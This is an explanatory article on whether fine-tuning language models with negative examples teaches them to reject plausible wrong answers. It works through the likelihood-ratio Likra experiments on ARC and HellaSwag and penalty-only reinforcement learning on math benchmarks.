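# Do negative examples teach language models to reject plausible wrong answers better than positive-only fine-tuning?

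## How language models learn from right and wrong answers

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing (pre-training) and then adjust it on a smaller, chosen set of examples (fine-tuning). The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), takes questions with good answers and raises the probability that the model gives to those answers. SFT is more exactly called "positive-only fine-tuning" when the set contains only positive examples, which are questions paired with correct answers. Other methods add negative examples, which are questions paired with answers labeled wrong, and lower the probability of those answers.

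Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, reported that a few hundred wrong answers raised multiple-choice accuracy far more than thousands of correct ones, using a scorer that contrasts two fine-tuned copies of one model. One alternative view is that correct answers alone can teach a model to reject plausible wrong ones. Another accepts the result but attributes the gain to the test's scoring, in which the model never sees the options side by side and the software ranks each by its own probability.

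### The likelihood of an answer

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question and the answer so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The likelihood of a whole answer is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write in essentially this form:

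p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the question, y is the answer, and y₁ to yₙ are its tokens in order.

Hamdan and Yuret took many of their questions from a set of grade-school science problems. One of them is "Which substance is a compound?", with the options sodium, chlorine, table salt and salt water. The answer is table salt; salt water is a mixture. Suppose a model gives "table" a probability of 0.25 as the first token, and then "salt" a probability of 0.80. The likelihood of "table salt" is 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20. If the model gives "salt" 0.50 as the first token and then "water" 0.50, the likelihood of "salt water" is 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. Researchers usually report the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The log-likelihood of "table salt" is ln 0.25 + ln 0.80, or about −1.61.

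The probabilities at each step come out of a function called the softmax. The network computes a raw score aᵢ for each token i, and the softmax converts the scores:

pᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

The results are always positive, and they add up to one because the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. When training raises the probability of one continuation, the total probability of the others must therefore fall, and vice versa. The same is true of complete answers, whose probabilities also add up to one.

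### Training on correct answers

A loss is a number that training tries to make smaller. For positive-only fine-tuning it is the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer:

L(SFT) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

yₜ is token t of the correct answer, and p is the model being trained. Developers average the loss over all the examples in the set.

Training on this formula also lowers the scores of wrong answers, which affect it only through the softmax. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, give the gradient, the direction in which one training step pushes the scores. It pushes the correct token's score up by one minus that token's probability, and every other token's score down by its own probability. With the numbers above, "table" gets +0.75 and "salt", the start of the wrong answer, gets −0.50, the largest downward push in the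 vocabulary. In theory, then, positive-only fine-tuning already pushes down the leading wrong answer the most.

That may not be enough, for two reasons. First, as Welleck and colleagues point out, the loss is designed to make the right token more probable, not to make it the most probable. Second, training changes scores only indirectly, through weights that every question shares, and test questions are deliberately kept out of the training set. Training on thousands of other science questions may mostly carry over as a habit of answering briefly and on topic, which helps "salt water" as much as "table salt".

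### Near misses

"Salt water" is a near miss, a wrong answer that is plausible because it closely resembles the right one. Hamdan and Yuret trace the importance of such examples to Winston's 1970 MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, about a program that learned concepts from scenes of toy blocks.

In the program's best-known lesson, Winston showed it two upright blocks with a third lying across them, labeled "arch", and it stored a description of the parts and how they related. He then showed it the same three blocks with the uprights touching, labeled "not an arch". The program compared this scene with its stored description, found that the main difference was the contact between the uprights, and added a rule that they must not touch. A scene without the support relations, also labeled "not an arch", led to a rule that the uprights must hold up the top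 piece. The last scene had a wedge on top instead of a brick and was labeled "arch", so the program widened its description to allow any prism there.

Each negative scene was useful because it differed only slightly from an arch. A heap of blocks would have differed from the stored description in many ways, and the program could not have determined which of them mattered. The analogy with language models is limited because Winston's program wrote down an explicit rule, whereas a training step on "salt water" lowers the probability of a string of tokens. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model also learns something like "a mixture is not a compound" from that step.

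### What each kind of training might do to the example

The table continues the illustration. Nobody measured these numbers.

| | table salt | salt water | everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| After positive-only fine-tuning | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| After a further penalty on "salt water" | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.58 |

Positive-only fine-tuning raised the probability of the right answer from 0.20 to 0.32, as its loss requires. But the near miss also grew by a factor of 1.6, with both gains coming out of "everything else", so a model that picks its likeliest answer still picks "salt water". The illustration shows the right kind of problem but exaggerates it a little. Hamdan and Yuret found that training on correct answers slightly lowered the likelihood of plausible wrong ones.

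The penalty puts "table salt" ahead of "salt water" by more than three to one. It also frees 0.30 of probability, all of which goes to "everything else" in this version. That could include "sodium chloride", which is another name for table salt, "sodium", which is another wrong option, or text that doesn't answer the question. If "sodium" alone ended up with 0.35, the model would still get the question wrong. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, identify the same gap in training that uses only failed solutions. Making those solutions less likely shifts probability to other outputs, but the failed solutions don't determine which ones.

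### Losses that use wrong answers

The most direct way to penalise a wrong answer is to reverse the SFT loss and minimise the answer's log-likelihood. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note two defects in this method. The loss doesn't specify what the model should answer instead, and it has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss by making an answer less likely long after the model has stopped giving it.

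Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced, avoids the missing floor with a small change:

L(UL) = −Σₜ Σ꜀ log(1 − p(c | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁))

The inner sum runs over the negative candidates c, the tokens that the trainer wants to discourage at step t. The full objective is L(SFT) + α × L(UL), where α sets the strength of the penalty. If "salt water" were a single token, its penalty would be 0.51 at a probability of 0.40 and 0.11 at a probability of 0.10, and would approach zero as the probability did. The gradient on the token's score also shrinks as its probability falls. The penalty doesn't specify which tokens gain the probability it removes, but the gradient gives some indication. With α at 1 and one negative candidate, a training step raises the score of every other token when that candidate holds more than half of the probability.

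Welleck and colleagues were trying to reduce repetition rather than falsehood. When their baseline model always chose the most likely next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text, so they penalised tokens that had already occurred. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, extended the method from style to content. They applied the ordinary loss to coherent replies and the unlikelihood loss to contradictory ones. The two sets of replies did not need to come from the same conversations.

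*Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) describes fine-tuning a three-billion-parameter model on 20 to 70 examples per task, using wrong multiple-choice options as negative examples. A loss term that compared the correct option with the wrong ones, adjusting for length, raised accuracy from 60.7% to 62.71%. Adding an unlikelihood loss on the wrong options raised it to 63.3%. The combined gain of 2.6 percentage points was much smaller than the 2025 gain.

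Direct preference optimization, or DPO, needs its examples in pairs: one prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define the loss on one pair as

L(DPO) = −log σ( β log [p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x)] )

Here p is the model being trained, and p₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy usually taken at the start of training. σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between zero and one, and β controls how strongly the method ties p to p₀. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely a response is under p than under p₀, and the loss falls as the chosen response's fraction grows relative to the rejected one's. A training step raises the log-likelihood of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻, with more weight on pairs that the model currently orders badly relative to the reference.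 Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

The two approaches measure progress differently in this example. With the first row of the table as the reference and β set to 0.1, the DPO loss starts at 0.693. Positive-only fine-tuning lowers the SFT loss on "table salt" from 1.61 to 1.14 but leaves the DPO loss at 0.693, because the likelihoods of both answers grew by the same factor. After the penalty, the DPO loss falls to 0.626. Likelihoods of 0.08 for "table salt" and 0.025 for "salt water" would give the same DPO loss, even though the right answer would have less than half its starting likelihood. Researchers call this outcome likelihood displacement.

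### Whose answers the model trains on

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model produces several solutions to a question, an automatic checker scores each one 1 if correct and 0 if incorrect, and training generally makes the correct solutions more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, as *ReSyn* (2026) describes. The checker replaces human raters or a learned model of their preferences, which makes the method especially useful in mathematics and programming, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

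Zhao and colleagues call it on-policy learning when a model trains on responses sampled from its current self. Off-policy learning uses responses from anywhere else, such as a textbook, a stronger model or an earlier version of the same model. Ordinary positive-only fine-tuning is off-policy, and so is penalizing wrong options that a test-writer wrote. DPO is harder to classify. In Rafailov and colleagues' recipe, both responses in each pair come from the reference model, but the pairs stay fixed while the model being trained changes. Wang and colleagues class DPO as off-policy.

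The source of a wrong answer matters because penalising an answer the model would hardly ever give has little effect. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared responses to 2,000 prompts and found that every starting model tended to give its own responses higher probability than responses from elsewhere. In *CroCo* (2026), DPO on another model's responses improved a nine-billion-parameter model by at most 1.7 points and often not at all, whereas DPO on its own responses won in 10 of 14 settings. DPO on the other model's responses still beat supervised fine-tuning on off-policy data, which is modest evidence for negative examples.

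### Three meanings of "rejecting" a wrong answer

In the simplest sense, a model rejects the wrong answer "salt water" if it ranks that answer below the correct one, "table salt". Most multiple-choice tests of this kind measure only this ranking, so a model passes with likelihoods of 0.002 for "table salt" and 0.001 for "salt water", just as it would with 0.32 and 0.10.

A model can also reject an answer by being unlikely to generate it, which is what matters to someone reading its replies. A model that gives "table salt" a probability of 0.32 and "salt water" 0.31 ranks the right answer first, but if it samples replies in proportion to their probability, it will give the wrong answer almost as often as the right one. Training may also make "salt water" very unlikely but "table salt" even less likely, so that the model rarely gives the wrong answer but still ranks it above the right one.

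The remaining sense of "reject" is recognising an answer as false when someone presents it. Rafailov and colleagues distinguish this from generation using the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should be aware of the misconception but should not assert it in half of its replies. Xu and colleagues had models search for errors in their own solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and found that this ability can be uneven. When a four-billion-parameter model rejected a solution, the solution was wrong 95.8% of the time, but the model caught only 12.5% of its wrong solutions. For an eight-billion-parameter model, the figures were 97.4% and 8.8%. Long proofs and calculations are harder to check than an answer like "salt water", so the low catch rates may not apply to short factual answers.

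Hamdan and Yuret tested only on multiple-choice benchmarks, so their accuracy figures measure how well their method ranks answers. Their scorer uses two copies of a model, which makes it awkward to generate text from.

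## The likelihood-ratio experiments and the sharp jump in accuracy

Hamdan and Yuret, at Koç University in Istanbul, released their paper in March 2025. They wanted to vary the number of wrong answers in training while holding everything else fixed. DPO makes that hard because it trains a single model on both responses in each pair. So they trained one model on correct answers (the positive head) and another on wrong answers (the negative head), and combined them only at test time. They called the combination Likra, from "likelihood ratio".

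### Two heads on one base model

Both heads start as the same pre-trained model and go through ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the same loss, but they train on different answers. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", the positive head trains on "table salt" and the negative head trains on "salt water". The procedure contains no penalty, and training raises the likelihood of "salt water" under the negative head just as it raises the likelihood of "table salt" under the positive head.

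The heads share nearly all their weights, because Hamdan and Yuret built each one as a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. *LoRA* (2021) introduced this method, which freezes the pre-trained model's weights and trains small additional matrices in each layer. The adapted layer multiplies its input by W + BA instead of the original weight matrix W, and training changes only B and A. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix W contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a B with 8 columns and an A with 8 rows would contain 65,536 in total. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA can cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. Likra is one frozen model with two such adapters, and swapping them switches between the heads.

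At test time, both heads compute the likelihood of every option, and each option gets the score

score(a) = log p⁺(a | q) − w × log p⁻(a | q)

Here q is the question, a is the option, p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities under the positive and negative heads, and w is the weight of the negative head. Likra picks the option with the highest score. In the invented example, positive-only fine-tuning gave "table salt" a probability of 0.32 and "salt water" 0.40, so the positive head alone would pick "salt water". Suppose the negative head gives them 0.10 and 0.50. With w at 1, "table salt" scores ln(0.32 / 0.10), or 1.16, and "salt water" scores ln(0.40 / 0.50), or −0.22. Likra now picks "table salt", the right answer, although neither head gives it the highest probability.

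### Why the difference tracks the odds of being correct

The subtraction has a justification in Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Imagine that some answers to question q come from a writer of correct answers and others from a writer of wrong ones. Suppose also that the heads are exact: p⁺(a | q) is the true probability that the first writer produces answer a, and p⁻(a | q) is the true probability that the second one does. For any answer a, Bayes' rule then gives

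P(correct | a, q) / P(wrong | a, q) = [p⁺(a | q) / p⁻(a | q)] × [P(correct | q) / P(wrong | q)]

The last factor is the prior odds that an answer is correct, which are the same for every option of a question and so don't affect their order. Taking the logarithm of the rest gives log p⁺(a | q) − log p⁻(a | q), which is Likra's score with w = 1. Ranking options by that score therefore ranks them by their odds of being correct.

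The result also holds for a test in which exactly one option is right. If the test-writer draws the options independently, the probability that option i is right is proportional to p⁺ for option i times the product of p⁻ over the other options. Dividing by the product of p⁻ over all the options, which is the same for every i, shows that this probability is proportional to p⁺ / p⁻ for option i.

An ordinary likelihood reflects both the correctness of an answer and other properties, such as how common its words are. Both heads give familiar phrases a higher likelihood than unusual ones, and the subtraction cancels this effect to the extent that the heads agree.

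Real heads aren't exact, especially after only a few hundred examples. The scoring also departs from the ideal. Hamdan and Yuret tested their models with software maintained by the research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* describes two scores that the software computes. One is the sum of log-likelihoods over an answer's tokens, which tends to favour short answers because each further token lowers the sum. The other divides that sum by the answer's length in bytes, which for plain English text is its length in characters. Hamdan and Yuret report the second.

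Bayes' rule doesn't include this division by character count. Suppose a 6-character option has a difference between the heads of 1.2, and a 30-character option has a difference of 3.0. The odds favour the longer option by a factor of about six, but the per-character scores are 0.20 and 0.10, so the shorter option ranks higher. When both differences are negative, the distortion favours the longer option. "Table salt" and "salt water" have ten characters each, so the division doesn't change their order.

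Oostermeijer (2026) found in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* that dividing a single model's score by answer length often over-corrects and creates a bias towards longer answers, and proposed computing a posterior probability with an explicit prior over answer length instead. Likra may not need the division, since both heads score the same string and much of the effect of length should cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Hamdan and Yuret don't report how much the division changes their results.

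### The science questions

The main experiments use the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, or ARC. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues collected its 7,787 questions from standardized science tests for grades 3 to 9 (*Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, 2018). Most questions have four options. The Challenge Set consists of 2,590 questions that two simple programs both answered wrongly. One program searched a large body of text for sentences matching the question and an option. The other chose the option whose words appeared most often near the question's words, relative to chance.

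That filter makes the Challenge Set a good source of near misses. One of its questions is which property of a mineral a person can determine just by looking at it. The answer is luster, but "mineral" is strongly associated with "hardness", one of the wrong options. A language model whose likelihoods partly reflect such associations will tend to choose wrong options like this one.

Hamdan and Yuret tested on the 1,172 Challenge questions that the software uses and trained on the other 6,615 questions in ARC. Going by the sizes that Clark and colleagues give, 5,197 of the training questions, or nearly four in five, came from the Easy Set, so they were easier on average than the test questions.

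The base model was Mistral-7B-v0.1, an open model with seven billion parameters. Hamdan and Yuret trained the positive head on each training question paired with its correct answer, and the negative head on the same question paired with a randomly chosen wrong option. They trained for one epoch, a single pass through the examples, and found that further passes didn't help the positive-only model. They updated the weights after every 8 examples (the batch size), or about 827 times over the full set.

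In training, the question appeared without its list of options or any other questions. In testing, the software placed 25 other questions with their correct answers before each test question to show the format, then scored each option separately. If the negative head received the same prompt, as the description suggests, it computed its likelihoods after 25 correct answers, although it was trained only on wrong ones.

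### The jump

Before fine-tuning, the base model answered 703 of the 1,172 test questions correctly (60.0%). Positive-only fine-tuning on all 6,615 correct answers raised this to 777 (66.3%). Likra got 952 right (81.2%), using that same fine-tuned model as its positive head and a negative head trained on 6,615 wrong answers.

Hamdan and Yuret also trained on smaller random samples and plotted accuracy against the number of examples. With positive-only training, accuracy climbs smoothly, by less than one point on average each time the number of examples doubles. Likra's accuracy jumped by nearly 15 points when the number of negative examples went from 64 to 128, which took only 8 more weight updates. Hamdan and Yuret call the range from 64 to 256 examples the critical phase, and estimate that each additional negative example in this range can improve accuracy ten times as much as each additional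 positive one.

Likra's jump in accuracy is abrupt, and not just because the plot has a logarithmic horizontal axis. On that axis every doubling of the number of examples takes up the same width, so even a learner that closes a fixed fraction of its remaining gap with each example would have a curve that looks flat, then steep, then flat again. But no single doubling can produce more than a quarter of such a learner's total gain, and one doubling produced nearly 15 of the 21 points Likra gained over the base model. The jump is also unlikely to be luck in the choice of test questions, since the standard error of an accuracy near 66% on 1,172 questions is about 1.4 points.

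It is less clear that the number of *examples* matters, because the runs used each example once, so doubling the examples also doubled the updates. Training twice on the same 64 wrong answers would also have given 16 updates and might have produced the same jump. The method also causes some delay at the start. The two heads are identical before training, so the difference between them is zero for every option, and the score can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones until training makes the heads differ.

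### Other models and a second benchmark

Hamdan and Yuret repeated the comparison with two more models, both already tuned to follow instructions, and with a second benchmark, HellaSwag. The figures are percentages of test questions answered correctly.

| Model | Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | Positive-only | Likra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | ARC | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | ARC | 63.7 | 64.1 | 80.6 |
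| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | ARC | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | HellaSwag | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | HellaSwag | 84.6 | 83.6 | 95.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

Likra beat positive-only fine-tuning in all six comparisons, by 12 to 18 points. On HellaSwag, positive-only fine-tuning lowered the two instruction-tuned models' accuracy by 1.0 and 0.6 points, even though the training set had 39,905 questions. Adding a negative head raised the same two models' accuracy by 12 and 18 points.

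Unlike ARC, *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) tests the ability to choose which of four endings follows a description of an everyday event, taken from a video caption or how-to article. People wrote the right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, which were then put through adversarial filtering, where endings that a classifier could detect were repeatedly replaced with ones it couldn't. Human raters then helped to remove machine-written endings that seemed realistic. The majority vote of five people was right 95.6% of the time, so Likra's best result is slightly above the human one.

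That doesn't necessarily show better judgement about events, because a negative head trained on tens of thousands of machine-written endings can learn to recognise machine-written text, which would be enough to find many of the wrong answers on this benchmark. As a precedent, Zellers and colleagues found that BERT scored 86.7% on SWAG, the benchmark that HellaSwag replaced, and still scored 74.8% when they removed the description and left only the endings. The ARC results are better evidence about factual knowledge, because people wrote ARC's questions for schoolchildren's tests.

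### Changing the ingredients

Since the positive head had gained so little from its training, Hamdan and Yuret replaced it with the base model and subtracted the negative head's log-likelihood as before. Likra worked about as well without fine-tuning on correct answers. Its learning curve was fairly similar, with the same jump at a few hundred examples, and its accuracy was again well above that of positive-only fine-tuning.

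Bayes' rule offers an explanation. Suppose that the base model's answers are a mixture, coming from the writer of correct answers a fraction c of the time and from the writer of wrong ones otherwise. If p₀ is the probability under the base model, then

p₀(a | q) / p⁻(a | q) = c × p⁺(a | q) / p⁻(a | q) + (1 − c)

The left side increases with p⁺ / p⁻, so ranking the options by either ratio gives the same order. A model that already produces a fair number of correct answers can replace the positive head.

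This version scores each option by its log-likelihood under the base model minus its log-likelihood after that model is trained on wrong answers. The scorer picks the option whose log-likelihood rose least, or fell most, during training. Because the score measures only this change, it doesn't depend on how likely the option was to begin with, and "salt water" loses the head start it had in the example.

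Hamdan and Yuret next varied w, the weight of the negative head. When w is zero, the score comes only from the positive head, and accuracy is that of positive-only fine-tuning. Accuracy rose as w increased, peaking at around 0.9 to 1.0. This fits the derivation, in which the correct weight is exactly 1. It also suggests that the negative head does much more than decide questions where the positive head's scores are nearly tied. In the invented example, any weight above 0.14 would have put "table salt" first, so if most questions were like that one, accuracy would have levelled off at a low weight.

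The last ingredient is the kind of wrong answer. Hamdan and Yuret built three training sets for the negative head, with the fine-tuned positive head unchanged:

- In the "incorrect" set, the answer was a wrong option for the same question, such as "salt water".
- In the "irrelevant" set, it was a wrong answer to some other ARC question. The compound question got "reduce the energy requirements".
- In the "unrelated" set, it came from a different benchmark. The compound question got "is playing the piano", from HellaSwag. Non-science answers from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, gave similar results.

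The more plausible the wrong answers were, the more they helped. Wrong options from the same question gave the 81% result. Unrelated text still brought Likra to about 70%, about four points above positive-only fine-tuning, which Hamdan and Yuret call surprising. A phrase about a piano contains no information about which substances are compounds, so roughly a quarter of Likra's advantage over positive-only fine-tuning doesn't require informative wrong answers. One possible reason is that a head trained on unrelated answers learns to ignore the question. Subtracting its likelihood would then correct for how common a phrase is in general. According to EleutherAI, OpenAI used a similar correction when evaluating GPT-3 on ARC.

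The comparison between incorrect and irrelevant answers is the most informative of the three. Both sets are wrong answers from ARC, written in the same style by the same kinds of test-writers. They differ in whether the answer belongs to the question. If the negative head had learned only what a wrong ARC option tends to look like, the irrelevant answers should have worked as well as the incorrect ones, but they didn't. So the head must have learned something about how a wrong answer relates to its question.

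### What happened to the likelihoods

To see what the heads had learned, Hamdan and Yuret took test questions and measured how training changed the likelihood of four kinds of text: the correct answer, the most likely wrong option, irrelevant text from ARC and unrelated text from HellaSwag. They measured this at several points in each head's training.

| | Positive head | Negative head |
|---|---|---|
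| Correct answer | rises | falls |
| Most likely wrong option | falls slightly | rises most |
| Irrelevant ARC text | falls | rises less |
| Unrelated HellaSwag text | falls | falls |

The changes are at most a few hundredths in log-likelihood per character, but they add up over an answer. A rise of 0.03 per character multiplies the likelihood of a 10-character answer by 1.35 and that of a 30-character answer by about 2.5.

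The positive head behaves as expected from the softmax, but the likelihood of the top wrong option falls so little that it remains a serious competitor. Hamdan and Yuret consider this the main weakness of positive-only fine-tuning.

The negative head was trained only on wrong answers, and nothing in its fine-tuning identified the correct ones. Irrelevant ARC text became more likely, presumably because it resembles the training answers in length, vocabulary and topic. Correct answers became less likely, even though they share that resemblance and fit their questions far better than irrelevant text does. This difference would be hard to explain unless the base model already contained some information about which answers were correct.

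If the base model can replace the positive head, it can equally well replace the negative one, but the paper does not test this. The score would then be the positive head's log-likelihood minus the base model's, and training would need no wrong answers. With exact heads and the same mixture as before, this score would also rank the options correctly. The measured changes go in the right direction, since correct answers became more likely and the leading wrong options slightly less likely. Hamdan and Yuret instead compare Likra with a positive-only model scored by its likelihood alone, so the 15-point gap reflects a change in scoring method as well as in examples.

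### The latent-knowledge interpretation

Hamdan and Yuret write that they still find the result "incredible". They reason that a few hundred wrong answers can teach the model very little, since learning that a flower doesn't become a leaf doesn't help it answer a test question about minerals. They conclude that the pre-trained model already had the knowledge it needed for the test questions, but that this knowledge was hidden by the probability it gave to other plausible answers. Training on negative examples "seems to flip a switch", after which the model separates accurate answers from merely plausible ones.

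A rough calculation supports the first step. For someone guessing among four options, learning the right answer provides two bits of information, and learning that one option is wrong provides about 0.4 bits. By the end of the jump, 128 negative examples had provided about 53 bits, all about questions that weren't on the test. Each positive example contains almost five times as much information as a negative one, but positive examples helped less, so the number of facts in the training data can't explain the pattern.

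Hamdan and Yuret present this as support for a version of the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. The original hypothesis, from *LIMA* (2023), is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that alignment, the later training that turns it into a useful assistant, teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment, so *LIMA* used just 1,000 prompts and responses. Hamdan and Yuret add that alignment teaches a preference for factual accuracy, which is a substantial addition because that preference isn't a matter of format.

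How much the hypothesis explains depends on what "knowledge" means. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that the hypothesis's central terms, including "knowledge" and "capabilities", have never had precise definitions. As a result, its supporters have offered quite different kinds of evidence for it, and its critics have been able to exploit the vagueness. The Likra experiments best support a narrow claim, that 16 to 32 updates to a small adapter are enough to bring out information in the base model that separates right options from wrong ones. It is harder to tell whether that information is about science or partly about how test-writers compose wrong options. Asking the questions differently might also have brought it out without negative examples.

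### No single model rejects the wrong answer

No single model in these experiments becomes better at telling true from false, though the phrase about flipping a switch suggests one does. The positive head is the ordinary fine-tuned model, which gets 66% of the questions right by itself. The negative head has learned to produce wrong answers, so it is more likely than before to answer "salt water" when asked about compounds. When Hamdan and Yuret write that the biggest effect of the negative head is to decrease the likelihood of incorrect answers, they mean their likelihood in the combined score. Wrong answers are rejected outside both models, when the negative head's score is subtracted from the positive head's, whereas unlikelihood training and DPO make wrong answers less likely within the model that will later have to answer.

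The experiments show that wrong answers contain a training signal that a scorer can use to rank options, but not that a model trained against wrong answers will stop giving them. Because the pair of heads can't easily generate text, Hamdan and Yuret recommend Likra for checking candidate answers, detecting hallucinations and taking multiple-choice tests. They also note that all their data were in English.

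The ratio is hard to use for generating text because a very improbable string can still have a high ratio. Suppose a garbled string has a probability of one in a billion under the positive head and one in a trillion under the negative head. Its ratio is 1,000, while "table salt" in the example had a ratio of 3.2. A program that searched all possible strings for the highest ratio would rank the garbled string above "table salt". A multiple-choice test avoids this problem because the test-writer has already limited the candidates to a few sensible phrases. Contrastive decoding, which generates text using a similar subtraction of log-probabilities, needs extra rules to exclude such strings.

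No independent replication of this result seems to have appeared, though one would take little compute. Fine-tuning on ARC took Hamdan and Yuret about 5 minutes on a single data-centre graphics card, and each evaluation took about 15 minutes on eight of them. Later work has used the finding without repeating the experiment. For instance, *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites the advantage of near misses as a reason to train a model that writes plausible wrong solutions. Hamdan and Yuret's code page still listed their paper as a preprint in March 2026, and it includes commands for a third benchmark, WinoGrande, for which the paper gives no results. In September 2026 the ACL Anthology, the main archive for computational linguistics, listed no published version on its author page for Deniz Yuret.

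## Penalising wrong solutions in mathematical reasoning

Likra only ranks answers that a test-writer has supplied. Mathematics is a more demanding test, in which a single model is trained and must write its own solutions. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* that penalising a model's wrong solutions, without rewarding right ones, can improve it about as much as the standard method of doing both.

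### Separating the rewards from the penalties

They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, with a checker that gives a solution +1 if its final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. Training then minimises

L = −P(right | x) + P(wrong | x)

Here x is the problem, P(right | x) is the model's total probability of producing a solution with the right final answer, and P(wrong | x) is the total for all other solutions. Zhu and colleagues trained some models on the first term alone (reward-only) and others on the second alone (penalty-only). Reward-only training resembles positive-only fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions. Penalty-only training discards the correct solutions and makes the wrong ones less likely.

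The reward-only and penalty-only losses differ only by a constant, because every solution is either right or wrong and so P(wrong | x) equals 1 − P(right | x). If training could use every possible solution, weighted by its probability, the two methods would take identical steps. In practice, training uses only a few samples. Reward-only training raises the probability of the sampled correct solutions and takes probability from everything else, including correct solutions that weren't sampled. Penalty-only training lowers the probability of the sampled errors and spreads the freed probability over the other solutions. Any difference in results therefore comes from limited sampling and other practical details of training.

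Zhu and colleagues trained two open models from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. In each round, the model wrote 8 solutions to each of 1,024 problems. The main comparison was with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 6 of 8 solutions are right, each right one gets a weight of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so GRPO already weights each error three times as heavily as each success when errors are this rare.

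### Accuracy over several attempts

Zhu and colleagues report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. To reduce noise, they sampled n solutions per problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged this estimate over the problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If one of four solutions is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct solution, so pass@2 is 0.5.

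Training can move pass@1 and pass@k in opposite directions. A model that solves each of ten problems 60% of the time has a pass@1 of 60% and a pass@8 of 99.9%. If, after training, it always solves seven of the problems and never solves the other three, pass@1 rises to 70% and pass@8 falls to 70%.

Of these measures, only pass@1 shows how often a model gives a wrong answer. At high k, pass@k shows whether the model can still produce a right answer at least once in many attempts, and luck can raise the score. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a pass@256 of about 23%.

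The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. AMC23 is a set of 40 problems from a 2023 school competition, and AIME 2025 has 30 problems.

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 | AMC23, k = 1 | AMC23, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Reward-only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
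| Penalty-only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Weighted variant | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

With this model, penalty-only training had no consistent advantage over reward-only training on a single attempt. It scored 1.6 points higher on MATH and slightly lower on the other two tests. The difference appeared with more attempts per problem (higher k). Zhu and colleagues write that reward-only training fell below the base model once k passed 8, though their figures show this on MATH at k = 4. Penalty-only training matched or beat the base model at every k on all three tests. Its lead on AIME 2025 at k = 256 was two problems.

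The result was clearer for Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without first writing out long reasoning. Zhu and colleagues trained it with long reasoning turned off. Penalty-only training reached a pass@1 of 94.0% on MATH, compared with 93.9% for GRPO and 94.5% for the original model with long reasoning turned on. Reward-only training brought no improvement and substantially lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23.

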